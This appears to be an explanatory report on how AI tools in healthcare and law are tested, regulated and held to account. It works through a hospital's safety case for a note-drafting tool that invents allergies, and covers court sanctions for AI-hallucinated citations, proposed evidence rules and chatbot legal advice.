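Suppose a hospital plans to use a note-drafting tool for 100,000 adult outpatient visits a year. One hazard is that a draft lists a penicillin allergy the patient doesn't have. (The figures in this example are made up.)

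The hospital first lists the possible causes of a wrong allergy entry. The software may miss the "not" in "I'm not allergic". The patient may mention a daughter's allergy, which the model then records as the patient's own. The model may also fill in the allergies heading in the note's template although nobody mentioned any. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns of a similar mistake, in which a tool records a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

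The harm is usually mild, because the patient gets a second-choice antibiotic that works. It can be severe if penicillin is by far the best treatment for a dangerous infection. The error can also outlast the visit. Patient Safety Learning points out that people may copy a false detail into referral letters, discharge summaries and later notes.

The hospital estimates how often the tool invents an allergy by running it on 5,000 visits without letting anyone use the drafts. A nurse checks every new allergy against the recording and finds ten invented ones, which would mean 200 a year. The hospital then adds two controls and tests each.

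| Control | Evidence | Invented allergies left per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 in 5,000 trial notes | 200 |
| The tool must link each allergy to the patient's words or leave it out | In 200 staged conversations, invented allergies fell from 40 to 20 | 100 |
| A program flags any allergy that isn't in the record, and the doctor must confirm it | Doctors removed 40 of 50 planted allergies | 20 |

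If one in ten of the remaining 20 patients needs penicillin before somebody corrects the record, two patients a year will get a second-choice drug. The hospital has to decide whether that is acceptable. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (April 2026) uses the common British standard of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". This means the hospital should keep adding controls until the next one would take far more money or effort than it is worth. In this case, the doctor could still ask about any new allergy before the patient leaves, which takes little effort.

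The estimate of 20 is uncertain. Ten errors in 5,000 notes could mean anywhere from about 100 to 370 errors a year, and doctors may catch as few as 67% of them. If both figures are at the bad end of their ranges, about 60 invented allergies a year will get through. The controls can also fail together. If the software mishears "not allergic", the transcript will support the false allergy, and a doctor who checks the transcript may confirm it. The hospital therefore can't yet claim that the tool adds no more than 25 false allergies a year. It can make a weaker claim or do more testing.

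A full case repeats this exercise for missing allergies, wrong doses, notes filed under the wrong patient and every other hazard the hospital can think of.

### England's two standards

Since 2009, England has required both the makers of health software and the organisations that use it to assess its safety, whether or not the software is a medical device. The DCB0129 standard applies to makers and DCB0160 to the organisations. Each must appoint a clinician trained in digital safety as its clinical safety officer, and keep a hazard log and a safety case. A maker can use one safety case for all its customers, but each hospital has to write its own because patients, record systems and working habits differ between hospitals.

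The current versions of the standards date from 2018, before anyone was drafting notes with large language models. NHS England acknowledges in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they don't deal adequately with AI. In 11 focus groups in 2025, makers, hospitals and safety officers all wanted to keep the standards mandatory but thought the existing ways of enforcing them were too weak. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page, and NHS England plans to publish a response before it revises the standards.

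"Mandatory" is also slightly too strong, because health organisations must "have regard to" the 2018 versions, which is a looser duty than complying with them. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from software suppliers, and NHS England expects to use those powers.

Many hospitals don't have the safety documents for their digital tools. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. In the median organisation that gave usable data, only 25.6% of digital tools had safety cases from both the maker and the organisation using them. Across all the tools with data, 70.1% had neither. Three hospital trusts reported using only three digital tools each, which suggests that some trusts don't know which tools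 they use.

The study covered digital tools of every kind, so it doesn't show how well hospitals document AI. A missing safety case doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous, but without one there is nothing to check the tool's updates against. No central body monitors compliance. Two of the researchers, Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), write in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that many clinicians didn't know they had legal duties when using such tools.

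NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers of note-drafting tools, where hospitals can find each supplier's evidence. The suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that they have submitted what it asked for. It doesn't endorse any of them, so a hospital shouldn't treat a listing as an approval.

### Testing before and after launch

A hospital can start by running the tool on recordings from its own clinics, including recordings of patients who have strong local accents or who speak through an interpreter. The main US guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, September 2025), advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool and whether they will test it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients.

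Next, the hospital can run the tool silently, as in the allergy example. This suits note-drafting tools better than chatbots, because the doctor and patient talk as they normally would. The doctor also writes a note as usual, so the hospital can compare the tool's errors with the doctor's. A silent run can't show how carefully doctors will read the drafts once they rely on the tool, so the hospital has to test that separately.

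NHS England wants hospitals to collect and analyse monitoring data after launch, independently of the manufacturer. It also advises them to watch for groups of patients who avoid the service because they don't want a tool listening to them. An audit of the notes would not reveal this problem, because those patients have no notes.

Monthly samples are slow to reveal a change in the underlying model, so the hospital should also rerun the same recordings after each update. To do this, it must know when an update has happened. The July letter therefore advises boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including updates to the supplier's AI model.

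Users can change what a tool does even when the supplier changes nothing. Many products let a doctor type instructions for how the note should look. A doctor who adds "and list anything I forgot to ask" is using a note-drafting tool as something closer to a clinical adviser, a use the hospital probably never tested.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. English hospitals report safety concerns through their own systems, which feed a national database. The US guidance recommends voluntary reports to an independent organisation that hides the hospital's identity, so that others can learn from the failure. These reports are a poor way to measure error rates, however, because doctors can't report errors they don't notice, such as an invented allergy.

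### How many hospitals test?

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI, such as software that estimates which patients will deteriorate, say they evaluate it. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey by the American Hospital Association in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Healthcare Dive reports that in 2024, 82% of hospitals using these tools evaluated them for accuracy, 74% checked them for bias and 79% evaluated or monitored them after launch.

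A study in *Health Affairs* found lower figures for 2023. According to Healthcare Dive, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had used their own data to test them for accuracy, and 44% had used it to test them for bias. Some of the gap may be real progress, but the 2023 figures count only testing on local data, so the two sets may not be comparable. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that the depth of evaluation varies, so hospitals that answer "yes" can have done very different amounts of work.

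Hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems, or had built their own models. A small rural hospital that buys a finished product is therefore among the least likely to know how well it works on its own patients.

None of these figures covers note-drafting tools or other generative AI. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals had generative AI built into their patient record system in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

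### What the American certificate covers

The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI brings together hospitals, technology companies and patient groups. Their guidance on the responsible use of AI has seven elements: policies and governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, incident reporting, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate based on this guidance. The following month, Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first award to a hospital network.

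Reviewers for the Joint Commission's AI certification may look at whether a hospital has written rules on permitted and prohibited uses, a plan for dealing with bias, and training for staff, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that they don't validate products. A hospital could therefore be certified while using a note-drafting tool that invents allergies, provided the hospital has a sound process for detecting such errors.

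The guidance tells hospitals to monitor each tool according to how close it is to decisions about care and what could go wrong. This is sensible, since staff can't check everything equally. But it also suggests that documentation tools need only periodic checks. A doctor may choose an antibiotic based on an earlier visit note, so by the guidance's own test some documentation tools need much closer monitoring.

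### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Courts have decided few cases about AI in medicine, and NHS England calls the law on liability "largely uncharted". Ordinary negligence law still gives some guidance, because courts in England and the US will usually ask whether the doctor acted as a competent doctor would have, whatever the software suggested.

A doctor who signs a draft without reading it, and so records an invented allergy, would struggle to defend that, especially as NHS policy requires users to review every draft. A colleague who later relies on the signed note has a much better defence. A doctor does nothing wrong by rejecting a tool's bad advice, but ignoring the tool can be negligent. If a doctor deletes a real allergy that the patient mentioned and the tool recorded correctly, the doctor is at fault for disregarding what the patient said, and the saved draft will make that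 easier to prove.

The hospital may have to pay even when the supplier caused the error. NHS trusts, which run England's hospitals, owe patients a duty of care that they can't pass on to a supplier. If nobody can establish who else is liable, or the supplier has too little insurance, the trust may have to cover the claim. It can still sue the supplier, but its chances depend on the contract. A hospital that writes its own note templates may also share the responsibility. In the US, malpractice law varies by state, and a hospital's liability may depend on whether it employs the doctor.

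This gives hospitals a good reason to test, but it can leave suppliers with little reason to improve their products, even though only they can redesign them. A supplier whose contract limits its liability loses little when its product reports an allergy the patient doesn't have.

### Who should do the checking?

The supplier knows the product best and can remove a hazard at its source. The MHRA expects makers of medical devices to reduce risks through design first, and to treat warnings as the weakest form of protection. But suppliers also want to sell their products, and foundation models let them build these very quickly. Mock and colleagues warn that quality assurance won't always keep up.

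Hospitals know their own patients and have less reason than vendors to overstate a product's performance, but few have the staff to test for rare errors. A third option is a central laboratory that tests products for everyone. Leaders of the Coalition for Health AI proposed a national network of such laboratories in 2023.

Rare errors are easier to measure through a laboratory that many hospitals share. Showing that a tool omits an allergy in fewer than 1 in 10,000 notes takes 5,000 hours of checking, which few hospitals could spare alone. If 100 hospitals share the work, each contributes only 50 hours.

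But the laboratory's result applies only to conversations like those it tested. It won't show whether the tool fails with one hospital's interpreters or files notes under the wrong patient in another's record system. Suppliers might also tune their products to a test that every customer relies on, so the laboratory would have to keep its recordings secret and replace them regularly. The laboratory should test for rare, severe errors and rerun its tests after each update, while hospitals check how the tool works with their own patients and staff. England's standards already divide the work between supplier and hospital, but they don't provide for shared testing.

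### Can a safety case be only paperwork?

Critics of assurance cases can point to the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated the work as documentation.

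Hospitals could easily repeat this mistake. A safety officer whose hospital has already bought a tool is under pressure to conclude that it is safe, and can write "doctor reviews the note" beside every hazard without measuring how many errors doctors miss. The available statistics wouldn't show this, because Oskrochi and colleagues counted safety cases rather than injuries, and the American surveys record whether a hospital tested a tool but not the results.

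Documents are still worth having. In the allergy example, writing out the numbers showed that the hospital couldn't support the claim it wanted to make. Counting injuries instead would take years if serious ones are rare, and many patients would never learn that a false allergy had changed their treatment. A certifier could get closer to measuring harm by asking each hospital for a few results from every tool, such as how many invented and missing allergies the hospital found, in how many notes, and whether it has ever switched a tool off as a result.

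## What takes the place of product approval in law?

In most countries a company can sell a legal research or drafting tool without showing any regulator how often it is wrong. In medicine, regulators review some products and also license the doctors who use them. Law relies almost entirely on regulating lawyers. Professional bodies license them, courts hold them responsible for whatever they sign, and lawyers have to decide for themselves which tools are good enough.

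### The lawyer's duties

The main US guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024. The committee explained how lawyers' existing duties, including confidentiality, apply to generative AI, and added no new ones. The opinion is not binding by itself, but judges cite it.

A competent lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do. How much of its output they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of a large pile of contracts needn't read every contract if they first tried the tool on a smaller batch and found its summaries accurate. This resembles a hospital's local test, but the committee suggested no sample size. If a lawyer checks 30 summaries and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 10%, or 100 bad summaries in a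 pile of 1,000 contracts.

Lawyers have less freedom with court filings. They must check the citations before filing and correct any false statement they have made to the court. Senior lawyers must also set rules for how the firm uses AI and train people to follow them.

The committee also said that a lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes entering facts into a drafting tool may charge for that time and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the drafting would once have taken. Hourly lawyers therefore earn money for checking the draft, while a lawyer on a flat fee earns nothing extra by looking up citations.

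### What courts require of anyone who files

In US federal civil cases, anyone who signs a filing already vouches that its legal arguments have a proper basis. From 2023, some judges also required filers to disclose whether they had used AI.

Several local courts in Florida had adopted their own rules on disclosing AI use, but the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) replaced them with a single rule from 15 June. Everyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, now vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If that is untrue, the judge can reprimand the signer, strike out the document, award costs or dismiss the case. Local courts may no longer demand disclosure of AI use, which seems right because a judge can't tell from it whether the citations are real.

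Under the Florida rule, signers vouch that a document has good grounds only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", but their promise about citations has no such qualification. A tenant who honestly believed a chatbot's invented citation has therefore broken the rule, although the judge doesn't have to punish them. If a filer accurately cites a real case that a higher court has since overruled, only the older duties cover that mistake, not this rule.

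Other courts have chosen differently. Canada's Federal Court expects a declaration when a filing contains AI-generated content. The Supreme Court of New South Wales requires anyone who uses generative AI for written submissions to verify the citations without relying solely on another AI tool. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, plans no special orders on AI, but a judge there has warned lawyers to expect sanctions if they cite nonexistent cases.

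### From a warning to a suspension

John Farris, represented by a court-appointed lawyer paid with public money, appealed against his sentence for drug offences in Kentucky. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the judges grew suspicious when they saw that the file containing his main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is Thomson Reuters's AI assistant. The judges then found three quotations that didn't appear in the sources cited. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed an increase in another defendant's sentence, when the court had upheld it.

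The lawyer admitted that a staff member had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to get a first draft, and that he had worked on the draft for six hours without properly checking the authorities. He had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, and the judges appreciated his candour. They still removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. They wrote that lawyers must know how a tool can go wrong even when it comes from a trusted supplier, and cited the tests of legal research products by Magesh and colleagues.

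Lawyers who lie about using AI are punished more severely. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, suspended an immigration lawyer for six months over a brief with hallucinations and false statements about how he had used AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals then barred him from the immigration courts for the same period (Mullane, 2026, *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*). He had argued that a requirement to disclose AI use or verify citations would protect the public well enough. An immigration lawyer who can't practice in either the appeals court or the immigration courts probably loses most of his work.

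In *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license*, Mach (2026) reports that a Canadian tribunal suspended a lawyer who had lied about using ChatGPT. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that a Cleveland lawyer who was dishonest about four invented cases and had committed other violations was suspended indefinitely in November. The Tenth Circuit (2026) only warned a man who appeared to have misused AI in writing his own brief.

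The table lists some of the penalties in between. The first is from Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* and the others are from UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

| Case (2026) | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Delaware federal court | $3,000 for each of two lawyers |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | $15,000 for each lawyer, plus the other side's legal fees (over $30,000) and double costs |
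| *Rivera v. Triad Properties* | Three-month suspension from one federal court, removal from the case and over $47,000 in fees |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Claims dismissed for good, a $15,500 penalty and over $94,000 in fees |

Some of this spread reflects differences in the lawyers' conduct. In *Whiting*, the lawyers had cited more than 24 fake authorities, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. But courts also differ in how harsh they are, as the law firm Kegler Brown found when it compared *Farris* with a decision issued by another appeals court four days earlier.

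### Do the penalties deter anyone?

The number of cases keeps rising. UIC Law Library counted 367 in US federal courts in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. Charlotin's worldwide list grew by about five cases a day between mid-May and 10 October, when Vaquill AI (2026) put the total at 2,184. But AI use is rising too, and the count might be even higher without the penalties.

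The penalties already look large enough to deter a lawyer who knows the odds. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours, which the lawyer values at $600. If an unchecked brief has a 30% chance of containing a fake citation, the court notices half of them and the penalty is $10,000, skipping the check costs an average of $1,500. A lawyer who thinks the chance of a fake is only 2% expects to lose just $100, and so skips the check. Courts would have to raise the penalty to $60,000 to change that lawyer's mind through penalties alone, but $10,000 would be enough if the lawyer were convinced that the real chance is 30%.

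Farris's lawyer seems to have misjudged the risk in this way. He told the court he wasn't familiar with CoCounsel, and he spent six hours improving a draft when looking up three quotations would have taken minutes.

Penalties probably work even less well on people without lawyers, who account for most of the US cases. They have no licence to lose, many can't pay a large fine, and few will have read about earlier cases.

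Courts could instead look up every citation automatically when a document arrives. This would catch most invented cases before a judge relied on them, but not real cases that the filer had misdescribed. It would also require a database free of invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of ChatGPT's invented decisions to his ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the invented decision's full text, with links to other invented cases, and removed it within days.

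### When the judge uses AI

Judges' offices make the same mistakes. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew decisions after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued a ruling with made-up quotations after an intern used ChatGPT. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had issued an order that named people who weren't parties to the case, after a clerk used the AI search tool Perplexity. Both judges later told a senator that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

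Hallucinated citations in a lawyer's draft can also end up in a court order. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, and in a Georgia divorce case the judge signed one that relied on two nonexistent decisions. An appeals court threw the order out in June 2025 and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500. Both the opposing side and the judge had a chance to notice the fake decisions before the order took effect.

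Official guidance gives judges considerable discretion over using AI. In July 2025, the body that administers the US federal courts issued interim guidance that allowed the courts to use AI but cautioned against using it for core judicial work, such as deciding cases. The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales accepts AI for summarising text but advises against it for legal research. Neither document requires anyone to test a particular product.

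The EU's AI Act will require some testing of AI tools for judges. Tools count as high-risk under the Act if they are intended to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Purely administrative software, such as a program that removes names from judgments, does not. From December 2027, makers of high-risk tools will have to meet the Act's requirements for them, including suitable accuracy.

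However, these makers will assess their own products, whereas device law requires the maker of a triage chatbot to get approval from a notified body. Whether a product is high-risk also depends on its intended customer. A research assistant intended for judges is high-risk, but the same software intended only for law firms usually isn't, even though what a lawyer files can end up in a judgment.

### When AI output is the evidence

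A patient who sues a doctor for missing a tumour might offer the court an AI system's report on the old scan. LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) mentions a similar example from the committee that drafts evidence rules for the US federal courts. If a radiologist testified that the tumour was visible, the patient would have to show that the radiologist's methods were reliable. It isn't clear that the patient would have to show the same about the AI system's methods if they offered its report without an expert witness.

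The same gap affects criminal trials. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (article summary reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standard for experts to AI evidence that a party offers without one. The party would have to show that the evidence helps the judge or jury, rests on enough facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, lists what a court would usually examine under the latest draft:

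- whether the training data represent the kind of people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the other side can get access to it
- whether the other side knows enough about how and why it works

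The draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced the result, although in exceptional cases good validation studies could be enough. If nobody can explain the result, the court should usually exclude it unless an expert can describe the training and show a low error rate. Validation would matter most for large language models, since nobody can fully explain how they reach an answer. Test results would be available for a cleared X-ray tool, but a court probably wouldn't admit a general chatbot's opinion of the same X-ray.

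The rule is far from taking effect. After a six-month public consultation, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, redrafted it and arranged to consult technical experts in the autumn. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest effective date more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

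Those who wanted to wait argued that there is no real problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already offer AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Bellin prefers the rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out statements made outside court. Furman's committee doubts that hearsay law fits AI evidence, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

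### People without lawyers

A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction has no lawyer to check the answer. In principle, US states let anyone publish general information about the law but usually let only lawyers apply it to a particular person's situation. A chatbot that tells the tenant "you can withhold your rent this month", rather than "tenants can sometimes withhold rent", seems to be giving legal advice, and chatbots do this constantly.

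Courts have barely begun to consider whether a chatbot that gives legal help breaks the law. In March 2026 Nippon Life's American insurance company sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a disability case she had settled. The insurer wants compensation for answering her many filings. OpenAI says the claim has no merit.

US consumer law has had more effect. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and in 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. Such enforcement gives companies a reason to test what they promise, but like device law it also gives them a reason to promise less, because a general chatbot can give the same advice without being advertised as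 a lawyer.

Strictly enforcing the licensing rules would hurt poorer people most. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. For someone with no other help, a chatbot's plain explanation of a court form can be very valuable, even if the chatbot sometimes gets a detail wrong.

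Bad advice can leave people worse off than no advice. A tenant who stops paying rent on a chatbot's advice might give the landlord grounds for eviction. An opponent in a lawsuit may also have to pay lawyers to respond to cases a chatbot invented. A state could sensibly allow chatbots to explain forms and procedures while requiring evidence from companies whose products advise people to stop paying, settle or let a deadline pass.

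Some regulators already allow supervised exceptions. Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has run a "sandbox" in which approved companies can offer legal services that the normal rules forbid, including through software, if they report data on the results. The court's regulators watch for three harms to customers: getting a wrong legal result, failing to use their legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying a service they didn't need. Companies have reported few complaints, but this is weak evidence of safety because someone who gives up a valid claim on bad advice may never learn that it was valid.

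England has a looser rule, under which only a few activities, such as conducting litigation, generally require authorisation. A chatbot can therefore usually give legal advice without it. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the courts. The client must approve each step, and the system can't suggest case law, where hallucinations are a particular danger. In medicine, UpDoc's maker similarly kept the language model out of insulin dosing. Named solicitors are responsible for Garfield.Law's work, and the firm must carry insurance.

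### Who has the evidence and who pays?

The table compares a legal research tool with an FDA-cleared device and with a US visit-note tool that falls outside device law.

| | Cleared device | Visit-note tool | Legal research tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests it | The maker, because the FDA requires it | The maker and the hospital, to whatever depth they choose | The maker, some large firms and a few researchers |
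| Who sees the results | The FDA, with a summary for the public | The maker, the hospital and sometimes its certifier | Mostly whoever ran the test |
| Who may catch an error | A clinician, if the device has one | The doctor who signs the note | The lawyer, then the opponent and the judge if the work reaches court |
| Who may have to pay | The doctor, hospital or maker | The doctor or hospital | The lawyer or their insurer |

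Many of law's failures become public, which gives it one advantage over medicine. Anyone can read what CoCounsel got wrong in Farris's brief, while the report of an invented allergy may never leave the hospital. But the court record doesn't give an error rate for any tool.

Requiring a government licence for every legal tool would be risky, because officials could then decide which research tools lawyers may use when challenging the government. A bar association could instead test products independently and publish the results without banning anything. That would help small firms most, since they can't run large trials.

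When a tool's error gets through, the supplier often pays nothing. The court in *Farris* penalised only the lawyer, and Farris has to wait for a replacement lawyer to file new briefs. In *Couvrette* the clients lost their claims for good. Clients can sue their lawyer for negligence, but in the US they usually have to prove that they would have won the original case. A tenant who relied on a chatbot has no lawyer to sue, and the developer's terms probably include a warning not to rely on the answer.
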